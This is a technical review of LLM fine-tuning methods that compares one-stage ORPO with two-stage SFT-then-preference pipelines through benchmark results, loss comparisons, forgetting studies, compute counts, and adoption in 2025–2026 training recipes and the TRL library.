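Running SFT first did not improve ORPO's results when the loss kept its SFT term. The length-controlled win rate was 14.8 per cent starting from the base model and 13.4 per cent starting from the SFT model, a difference within the margin of error. Dropping the SFT term after the SFT stage raised the win rate to 24.1 per cent.

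That comparison is the best controlled in the experiment, because both runs had the same starting model, data and length of training. They differed in the loss and in the learning rate, which was the best found for each run (1 × 10⁻⁶ with the SFT term and 5 × 10⁻⁷ without).

The drop of more than ten points when the SFT term is kept suggests that the term does harm at this stage, rather than being merely redundant as Gorbatovski and colleagues had expected. One likely reason is that the SFT model has already trained on every chosen answer, and the term devotes most of each update to imitating those answers again.

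Meng and colleagues' weak second-stage results for ORPO, which kept its SFT term, fit this pattern.

It is harder to tell why one-stage ORPO falls short when it starts from a base model. The SFT term may outweigh the preference term, or a single learning rate may not suit both. The two-stage models cut the learning rate to about one-twelfth of its first-stage value for the second stage. A single run that gradually shifted weight from the SFT term to the preference term, with the usual learning-rate decay, would help to separate these explanations.

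### How fair the comparison was

One-stage ORPO may have been under-tuned. It did best with the highest λ, the highest learning rate and the longer training time in the search, so better settings may lie outside the range tested. It would have been reasonable to try a λ of 2 or a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rate Meng and colleagues used for SFT.

The two-stage models had room for improvement too. Alignment-only ORPO did best at the lowest learning rate tried, and the team had not yet tuned β. To catch up, one-stage ORPO would need another 9.3 points from better settings, more than its entire advantage over SFT. That is possible, but nothing in the results suggests it is likely.

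The SFT baseline was trained for one epoch and the best one-stage runs for two, so part of one-stage ORPO's 8.1-point gain could come from a second pass over the chosen answers. A comparison with an SFT model trained for two epochs would have isolated the preference term's contribution.

The reported standard errors reflect the choice of prompts but not the variation between training runs. If each of the 805 prompts counted as a simple win or loss, a raw win rate of 17.8 per cent would have a standard error of 1.35 points. The reported 1.17 is a little lower, as expected when the judge gives graded preferences. Different training seeds are unlikely to explain a gap of nine points, but they could explain ASFT's gap of two.

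The two-stage models in the Llama experiment may even have been at a disadvantage, because SFT and preference training used the same prompts. Raghavendra and colleagues never did this in their own experiments because it had lowered performance in early tests.

The main limitation is the narrow scope. The team used one base model and one dataset, and tested the results only on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. They did not run IFEval, so the experiment cannot settle whether one-stage training helps a model follow exact constraints, where Hong and colleagues reported their clearest lead over Zephyr. They also did not test harmful requests.

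### From the 2025 version to the 2026 version

The comparison of one stage with two was more prominent in the first version of the paper. In the February 2025 abstract, Gorbatovski and colleagues wrote: "We first show that one-stage methods underperform two-stage methods." They kept that sentence in the abstract listed on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They removed it from the ICML 2026 version, where they instead use the move to two stages to compare all the losses on equal terms. In the new abstract, they emphasise the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses.

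The 2026 version reports the same one-stage scores as the 2025 version and adds no one-stage runs, so its evidence against one-stage training is no broader. Its additions, which include maths tests, MT-Bench scores, a significance test and a third base model for the chat experiments, all concern two-stage training.

The first abstract also understates the benefit of the second stage. It describes adding an SFT stage and β to ORPO, then reports a gain of 3.46 points, but that gain came from tuning β alone in a model that already had an SFT stage. In the earlier experiment, moving from one stage to two gave a gain of 9.3 points.

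### Tuning β

For the remaining chat experiments, the team ran SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. It tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with four learning rates.

Compared with β = 1, the best β raised the LC win rate of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.46 points for alignment-only ORPO and 8.27 points for ASFT. The effect was larger on a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B, where tuning β added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. For this task, GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with reference summaries.

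These gains are slightly overstated because the team chose the best setting by its score on the same benchmark. The best β also varies by task. For ORPO it was 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for Mistral 7B, but 0.001 for a Qwen model trained on mathematics.

The team did not try β in a one-stage run, where it might help too.

### Eight losses after the same SFT stage

With tuned settings, the team compared eight preference losses. Four are pairwise: DPO, SimPO, alignment-only ORPO and IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared error around a target gap. The team classed the other four as pointwise: ASFT, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO. All scores are win rates in per cent except those for MT-Bench, which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 judged.

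| Loss after SFT | Type | Llama 3.2 3B, LC | Llama 3.1 8B, LC | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.02 | 10.27 | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
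| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

ORPO has the highest LC win rate on the larger model, but that lead depends on one successful run. Its three best settings averaged 25.67 per cent, while those of DPO, SimPO and IPO averaged 26.16, 26.99 and 27.07 per cent respectively. The four pairwise losses seem to have performed about equally well.

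On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both benchmarks. IPO had the best LC win rate, 24.5 per cent, and Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, reached 22.5 per cent. DPO and alignment-only ORPO are pairwise, so their LC win rates must lie between those two figures.

That is far above the 14.7 per cent of the released one-stage model, Mistral-ORPO-β. But Meng and colleagues' two-stage DPO model scored only 15.1 per cent, although it used the same base model and two datasets. The choice of settings or the test set-up can evidently change a two-stage score by more than seven points. ORPO's tie with DPO in Meng and colleagues' comparison may therefore have depended on how well they tuned DPO.

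### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the type of loss matters. There are 70 ways to split eight losses into two labelled groups of four. On Llama 3.1 8B, the actual grouping gave the largest difference in average score of the 70, so p = 1/70, or about 0.014, which is the smallest value possible with this test.

The result means only that the four pairwise losses took the top four places. They did so on all four measures (LC win rate, raw win rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench), but these are not independent confirmations, because all four were taken on the same eight models. On the 3B model, p was 0.014 for both the raw win rate and Arena-Hard, 0.057 for the LC win rate and 0.443 for MT-Bench.

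The two groups also differ in other ways, because some losses use a reference model and some normalise for length. Cal-DPO's loss includes a DPO-like comparison of the two answers, so it is not purely pointwise.

Better evidence comes from pairs of losses that use the same score for each answer. ORPO and ASFT both use the log-odds, and on Llama 3.1 8B the pairwise loss led by 7.4 LC points. The team repeated this comparison on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models and added two other scores from recent papers, AlphaPO and a variant of DPO called forward-KL f-DPO. The table gives average accuracy over six maths tests with checkable answers, in per cent:

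| Score used in the loss | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward-KL f-DPO | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version did better in all six cases, and the advantage was larger on the 14B model. DPO scored 30.2 and 32.8 per cent on the two models, about the same as ORPO. Since ORPO's preference term works about as well as DPO's after a separate SFT stage, the odds ratio is unlikely to be the reason one-stage ORPO underperforms.

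Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. For some prompts all the answers are fairly likely, and for others they are all unlikely. A pointwise loss makes the model correct these differences between prompts, while a pairwise loss requires only a gap between the two answers to the same prompt.

They tested the idea with very small neural networks and artificial data. When the prompts differed in this way, pairwise losses ranked answers more accurately in networks of intermediate size. The smallest networks couldn't make the correction, and the larger ones could do both jobs.

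This explanation fits the results for the 3B and 8B models. But the team classified tasks as easy, intermediate or hard after seeing the scores, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

### How much SFT data a second stage needs

A separate SFT stage would be less attractive if it needed a large dataset. To measure how much data it needs, the team trained seven SFT models on between 1 and 100 per cent of UltraChat and applied each preference loss to them. Small fractions of the data gave most of the benefit. In the 2025 version, Gorbatovski and colleagues reported that increasing the data from 3 to 5 per cent, or from about 6,200 to 10,400 dialogues, could more than double the final LC win rate.

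In the 2026 version, reaching at least 95 per cent of the full-data score took 5 to 10 per cent of UltraChat, and the losses levelled off at around 10 per cent. With less data than that, the choice of loss mattered more. DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did best when the SFT model had seen only 1 to 5 per cent of UltraChat.

The team also applied the losses directly to the base model, and each scored far lower than it did after a full SFT stage. These runs left out ORPO's SFT term and used settings tuned for a model that had already been through SFT, so they do not test ORPO as Hong and colleagues designed it.

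Raghavendra and colleagues studied the related question of how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT answers and preference pairs. They trained more than a thousand models, each on 100 to 20,000 examples, for summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

SFT alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more examples, the best results usually came from a small SFT stage followed by preference optimization on most of the data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 examples with three quarters used for SFT.

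Prices rarely changed this advice. With GPT-4o as the annotator, an SFT answer cost about $0.0023 and a preference judgement about $0.0011. Published estimates for human annotators are $0.50 to $1.00 per answer and about $0.67 per judgement. SFT data was the better purchase only when the budget was small or when an answer cost much less than a judgement.

Raghavendra and colleagues trained with two preference losses, DPO and KTO, but not with a merged objective. ORPO trains only on pairs and uses the chosen answers as SFT data, so it comes close to the split they recommend. A direct test would compare ORPO on 10,000 pairs with SFT on 1,000 answers followed by preference training on 9,000 pairs.

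### A small model that did without SFT

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found that DPO could work almost as well without an SFT stage. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one.

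| Training of GPT-2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The four results are within 0.6 points of one another, and Feng and Yang ran each procedure only once. They report the differences without claiming statistical significance.

The result is less surprising given that the task has only two possible labels. Feng and Yang write the DPO loss without a reference model, as −log σ(β·(log P_w − log P_l)). With two labels, P_l equals 1 − P_w, so at β = 1 the formula reduces to −log P_w, the SFT loss. They used β = 0.2, which changes the scale but not the information the model receives. They note that the preference signal here closely resembles the supervised one.

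A chat model has a different problem because it must learn the form of a good answer from an enormous number of possible texts. Feng and Yang also tested the continuation of Shakespeare's sonnets, with 131 poems for training, but their study has little bearing on ORPO because they did not test a merged loss or use a chat benchmark.

### The case for training on both at once

A second training stage can undo some of the first. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that this makes separate stages worse than joint training. They measure a model by its combined loss:

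F(θ) = λ·f_DPO(θ) + (1 − λ)·f_SFT(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, f_DPO is the DPO loss on a preference dataset, and f_SFT is the SFT loss on a separate dataset. λ here is a share between 0 and 1, so 0.5 weights the two losses equally.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, with a DPO loss of (θ − 1)² and an SFT loss of (θ + 1)². The average of the two losses is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals 1. Training with DPO first and then with SFT until convergence leaves the model at θ = −1, where the average is 2. Training longer in either stage doesn't help, because the final stage always moves the model to the minimum of its own loss.

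Fernando and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple kind of language model, in which the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. For some datasets, the combined loss after separate stages stays above its minimum by at least a constant amount, however long the stages last. This holds for every λ between 0 and 1.

They also propose a joint method called ALRIGHT, which at each step makes a DPO update with probability λ and an SFT update otherwise. For the same kind of model, they prove that after T steps the gap between ALRIGHT's combined loss and the best possible one is at most a constant times log T/√T. The value of log T/√T is 0.092 for 10,000 steps and 0.014 for a million. A second method, MAXRIGHT, updates the model at each step on whichever loss is further from its own best value, after weighting.

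The theorem is a weaker argument against the usual pipeline than it may seem:

- It shows that the problem exists for some datasets, not for all. If one set of parameters is best for both losses, there may be nothing to forget.
- The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order.
- It concerns long training, whereas developers usually keep the DPO stage short and its learning rate low.
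- A low combined loss is not the same as good answers. DPO can make the chosen answers less likely, which raises the SFT loss, and still improve the model's replies.

### The experiments on forgetting

Fernando and colleagues tested their methods on Llama 3 8B, using LoRA. The preference pairs came from HH-RLHF and the SFT data from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions answered by GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those in the HH-RLHF test data. The three columns for each test show different balances between SFT and DPO, and all figures are percentages.

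| Method | Win rate, 3:1 | Win rate, 1:1 | Win rate, 1:3 | MMLU, 3:1 | MMLU, 1:1 | MMLU, 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 | 73.18 | 72.80 | 72.68 |
| Weighted sum of both losses | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 | 73.45 | 73.40 | 72.29 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 | 74.66 | 72.65 | 75.50 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 | 72.35 | 73.42 | 74.24 |

Joint training's win rate was 19 to 31 points higher than that of separate stages. The results on MMLU are mixed. ALRIGHT scored below separate stages at 1:1 and MAXRIGHT did so at 3:1, although Fernando and colleagues write that their two methods consistently beat the others on this benchmark.

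The large lead in win rate may depend on the two datasets. GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers, while the answers in HH-RLHF came from models from 2022 or earlier. A model that drifts towards the style of HH-RLHF in a later DPO stage would lose some of what it learned from GPT-4, which would probably lower its win rate with a GPT-4 judge. That would be real forgetting, but of a kind that occurs when the SFT data is better than the preference data.

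The comparison also lacks a model trained with SFT alone, so readers cannot tell whether the DPO stage improved or damaged the two-stage models. Their win rate did not rise steadily with more DPO, which could mean the settings were poor.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines a related risk, that one round of DPO erases the effects of an earlier one. Its experiments train a model on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF and then on the helpfulness pairs, or in the reverse order. They measure the reward margin, which is how much more the training has raised the likelihood of the chosen answers than of the rejected ones.

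When DPO training on helpfulness followed DPO training on harmlessness, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6 per cent. In the opposite order, the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8 per cent. The model still preferred the right answer in 61.4 and 55.4 per cent of the earlier pairs, respectively, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. The model therefore forgot only part of its earlier training, and how much it forgot depended on the order. Because both stages used DPO, these experiments do not show how much a model forgets of its SFT stage.

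### Why the two sets of results can both be right

Fernando and colleagues found that continuing SFT during preference training helped, but in the Llama 3.1 8B experiment, keeping ORPO's SFT term in the second stage lowered the score by more than ten points. The most plausible explanation is that the SFT data differed. ORPO's SFT term trains on the chosen answers from the preference pairs, which the model had already seen in its SFT stage, while Fernando and colleagues used a separate dataset with content that the preference pairs lacked.

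Fernando and colleagues' joint methods also differ from a merged objective such as ORPO because they use the DPO loss, which requires a reference model. In the DPO-first set-up, that model comes from an earlier SFT run on the chosen answers. The paper lists ORPO among the methods that do not allow separate datasets for SFT and preferences.

A developer who wants to preserve skills from a separate SFT dataset, such as coding or long dialogues, therefore has some reason to keep using that data during preference training. Standard ORPO does not do this, because its SFT term uses only the chosen answers.

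## Compute costs and the training recipes developers published

A one-stage method that scores lower than a two-stage pipeline can still be worth using if it needs much less computation. Hong and colleagues claim that ORPO takes less than half the computation of earlier methods, because it needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage. Counting the operations gives a smaller saving, which disappears if ORPO trains for a second epoch.

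### Counting the passes

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model computes the probability of an answer, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. If one forward pass over one answer counts as one unit, each preference pair costs:

- 3 units in SFT, which processes only the chosen answer (1 forward, 2 backward);
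- 6 units in ORPO, which processes both answers (2 forward, 4 backward);
- 8 units in DPO, which adds a forward pass through the reference model for each answer. The reference model is frozen, so it needs no backward pass.

An ORPO step takes a quarter less compute than a DPO step. Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO halves the number of forward passes, from four to two, but it needs just as many backward passes, which account for half of DPO's compute.

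| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Units per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO, one epoch | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| SFT, then alignment-only ORPO, one epoch each | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| SFT, then DPO, one epoch each | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| ORPO, two epochs | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The number of epochs matters more than the choice of loss. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, one-stage ORPO did best with two epochs, which used 12 units of compute per pair. SFT followed by alignment-only ORPO used 9 units and scored 9.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.

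The count applies when all answers have the same length and the program keeps every intermediate result in memory. Many developers use gradient checkpointing, which discards most of these results and recomputes them during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass for every answer in training, so an ORPO step takes 8 units and a DPO step 10. ORPO's saving per step then falls to a fifth.

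### Storing the reference values

Because DPO's reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probability for each answer once and store the results, rather than run the model at every training step. For UltraFeedback, this means storing about 122,000 numbers, or half a megabyte. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, accepts these precomputed values, according to its release notes, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*.

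Computing the values costs 2 units per pair, and every epoch of DPO after that costs 6, the same as ORPO:

| DPO training | Reference model run at every step | Stored values |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 8 | 8 |
| Three epochs | 24 | 20 |
| Twelve one-epoch runs to compare settings | 96 | 74 |

For a single epoch, storing the values doesn't reduce the arithmetic, but it frees the memory the reference model would take up during training. Storing them helps more when a developer tries many settings, because every run can use the same SFT model and the same stored values. The search in the last row takes 77 units, including 3 for SFT. Twelve one-epoch runs of ORPO take 72, so the two approaches use nearly the same amount of compute.

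### Memory

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes ORPO as "one model, one forward pass, one loss" and says it uses 50 per cent less memory than DPO. A program can batch the preferred and rejected answers into one model call, but that call still takes as much computation as two forward passes. The memory figure is correct only for the model weights, since DPO loads two models and ORPO loads one.

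Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser's state. DPO's frozen reference model, which ORPO doesn't need, adds only 2 more. For a model with 7 billion parameters, DPO therefore takes about 126 GB and ORPO about 112 GB, a saving of 11 per cent before counting activations.

With LoRA there may be no saving, because the program can switch off the added weights and use the original model as the reference.

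### Measured training times

Hong and colleagues timed one epoch of training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with two A100 GPUs. DPO took 12.6 hours and ORPO took 5.5, or 56 per cent less. The DPO time does not include SFT.

Less arithmetic alone would have cut the training time from 12.6 hours to only about 9.5. The rest of the saving probably came from using less memory. ORPO could fit four pairs on each GPU at once, while DPO could fit only one, and GPUs work less efficiently on very small batches. The team also split the model's weights between the two GPUs, so the GPUs had to exchange weights during every pass. DPO's smaller batches required four times as many exchanges for the same amount of data.

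The measured advantage therefore depends on the hardware. On GPUs with more free memory, DPO could also use larger batches, and the gap should move closer to the 25 per cent from the count.

The next table extends the measurement to whole pipelines. It assumes that SFT runs at the same speed per unit as ORPO, and that DPO does too once the reference model is removed from memory.

| Training of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback | Hours on two A100s |
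|---|---|
| ORPO, one epoch | 5.5 (measured) |
| SFT, then alignment-only ORPO | 8.3 |
| SFT, then DPO with stored reference values | 10.1 |
| ORPO, two epochs | 11.0 |
| SFT, then DPO with the reference model in memory | 15.4 |

One epoch of ORPO is the cheapest option, but a two-stage pipeline with stored values takes less time than two epochs of ORPO.

ORPO's saving is larger when compared with Zephyr's recipe, whose SFT and three epochs of DPO take about 2.06 million units if all examples are equally long. One epoch of ORPO takes 0.37 million, less than a fifth as much, but most of that difference comes from how much training Zephyr's developers chose to do.

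All these amounts are tiny compared with the compute used for pretraining. ORPO's measured saving of 7.1 hours on two GPUs is about 14 GPU-hours. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the first of three pretraining phases for its 16-billion-parameter model, which is for Italian and other languages, used 256 A100s for about eight days. That is about 49,000 GPU-hours.

### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Most developers who documented their training stages in these years ran SFT first and preference training second.

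*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes the training of Ling, a family of models with up to about 300 billion parameters. Cost was a central concern for the developers, who trained the models without top-end GPUs, but they still used SFT followed by DPO. They repeated the two stages in cycles, each time using the best model so far to improve the data for both.

The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, also ran SFT and then a separate alignment stage. *Apertus* (2025) gives the reason as "following established practices" and cites the reports on several earlier models. The developers used TRL for both stages, and TRL already included ORPO, so they had the software to run it.

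OLMo 2 adds a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), after SFT and DPO, according to *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025). In RLVR, a program checks the model's answers, for example to maths problems. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 follow the same order. SmolLM3's developers ended with a DPO-style loss called anchored preference optimization (APO).

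EngGPT2's developers also followed SFT with APO, on 128 A100s. They cut the maximum text length from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens for this stage because processing two answers per prompt doubles the memory needed for the forward pass. ORPO also processes both answers, so it would not have avoided this increase in memory. In a merged run, the shorter limit would have applied to the SFT data too.

Developers have released far fewer models trained from a base model with ORPO. KAIST AI lists three of its own, all Mistral models, and the larger Zephyr-ORPO started from a base Mixtral model. All four date from the spring of 2024, and comparable later releases are hard to find.

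### Reasons for keeping the stages apart

In *FuseChat-3.0*, Yang, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in more detail than most why they ran SFT before DPO. They used answers from larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to improve smaller instruct models. These answers differed from what the smaller models would write, and preference training works poorly on such unfamiliar text. SFT on the best answers narrowed the gap.

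Their data would also have been difficult to use in a merged objective:

- They had no suitable reward model for Chinese, so they could not rank the answers to about 10,000 Chinese prompts. They used these prompts for SFT only. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt.
- For SFT on general instructions, they chose the best answer from any of the larger models. For DPO, they paired the best and worst answers from the same model, so that the pair would not differ merely in one model's style. In ORPO, a single chosen answer has to serve both purposes.

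Yang and colleagues reported a gain of 37.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They started from models already trained with SFT, so the result doesn't show whether a base model needs separate SFT and preference optimization stages.

A separate SFT stage also produces a model that others can study, which a merged run does not. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that few developers release a model from every stage (OLMo is an exception), and that this has held back research on what each stage does.

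Bhatia and colleagues give the more general reason that preference training after SFT is more stable and produces better models. They cite Raghavendra and colleagues, whose experiments did not include a merged objective. The explanation from Yang and colleagues has the same limitation. Both explanations are reasons to include SFT somewhere in training, and ORPO already includes it.

### What adoption can and cannot show

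ORPO's rarity in these recipes is only weak evidence that it produces worse models. Developers copy methods that worked for others, so the recipes are not independent. A team that plans a reinforcement-learning stage has little to gain from shortening the stages before it. If merging saves only a few hours on a project that takes months, a developer may not think it worth testing, even if it works equally well.

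The available data also influence the choice. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five widely used open preference datasets. One is named ORPO, after the method, but they treated it as a DPO dataset and trained on it after SFT.

They also trained a Llama 3.1 8B model with DPO on each dataset, using identical settings. Its IFEval score was 72.5 per cent after SFT, 71.7 after DPO on the ORPO dataset and 80.4 after DPO on Tülu 3's preference data. A developer can therefore gain more from better preference data than from a different loss, which may be why recent teams have put more effort into their data.

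ORPO's low adoption shows that few teams have found its advantages large enough to change their usual process. This is evidence about its practical value, but it cannot replace a controlled comparison.

### ORPO in the TRL library

Hugging Face added ORPO and CPO to its TRL library in version 0.8.2 (Hugging Face, *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*). It later moved both to the library's experimental section, along with PPO and several other methods (Hugging Face, *Releases*).

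ORPO was still not among the stable methods in Hugging Face's TRL library when version 1.0 came out on 31 March 2026. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) lists SFT, DPO, reward modelling and two reinforcement-learning methods as stable. A method's promotion to stable depends on how many people use it relative to the work of maintaining it. The announcement named KTO, a loss that needs only single answers labelled good or bad, as a candidate for promotion, but not ORPO. By August 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* listed KTO as stable and ORPO as experimental.

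ORPO's experimental status in Hugging Face's *TRL* library suggests that demand for it is modest. The status is not a judgement of quality, since PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, is experimental too. According to *TRL*'s PyPI page, experimental features may change or disappear in any release without notice, so anyone who relies on ORPO is therefore safer staying on a fixed version of the library.

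According to Hugging Face's comparison of training libraries, LLaMA-Factory supports ORPO through TRL, while OpenRLHF and torchtune support only DPO for preference training.

Published examples can also lead users away from the one-stage method. The quick-start code in Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer* loads Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, although the text calls it the base model, so a user who copies the code runs ORPO as a second stage. The example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-sixteenth of the rate Hong and colleagues used. That may suit a model already trained for chat, but it is probably too low for a base model.

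### Where people still choose ORPO

ORPO's remaining users include people with limited hardware and researchers who want its SFT term. Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer* recommends it for saving compute and memory. Diehl's *Fine-tuning with ORPO and Unsloth* gives a recipe for small budgets that uses a memory-saving library and an 8-bit optimiser. However, the recipe's three epochs take 18 units of arithmetic per pair, more than one epoch of SFT plus one of DPO.

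*Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption* (2025) describes an academic project that tried DPO and ORPO on two A100s. The paper notes that ORPO normally starts from a base model, but the researchers ran it after instruction tuning so that both methods would have the same number and order of stages. This made the comparison cleaner but gave up the saving from skipping a stage.

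Other researchers chose ORPO for its results. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) presents a method for correcting a fact in one language so that the model also gives the corrected answer in another. In an English-to-Chinese test, ORPO's average score was at least three points higher than DPO's, and ORPO was better at leaving unrelated answers unchanged. DPO made the model worse than SFT alone did, which the researchers attributed to DPO's lack of an SFT term. They too used ORPO as a second phase.

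The case for one-stage ORPO is strongest when a developer has a base model and preference pairs but no other SFT data, wants to train all the weights, and has little GPU memory. Even then, the developer could run SFT on the chosen answers and then alignment-only ORPO or SimPO, which also needs no reference model. This two-stage route takes 9 units of compute per pair instead of 6, so the merged run uses less compute only if one epoch is enough.
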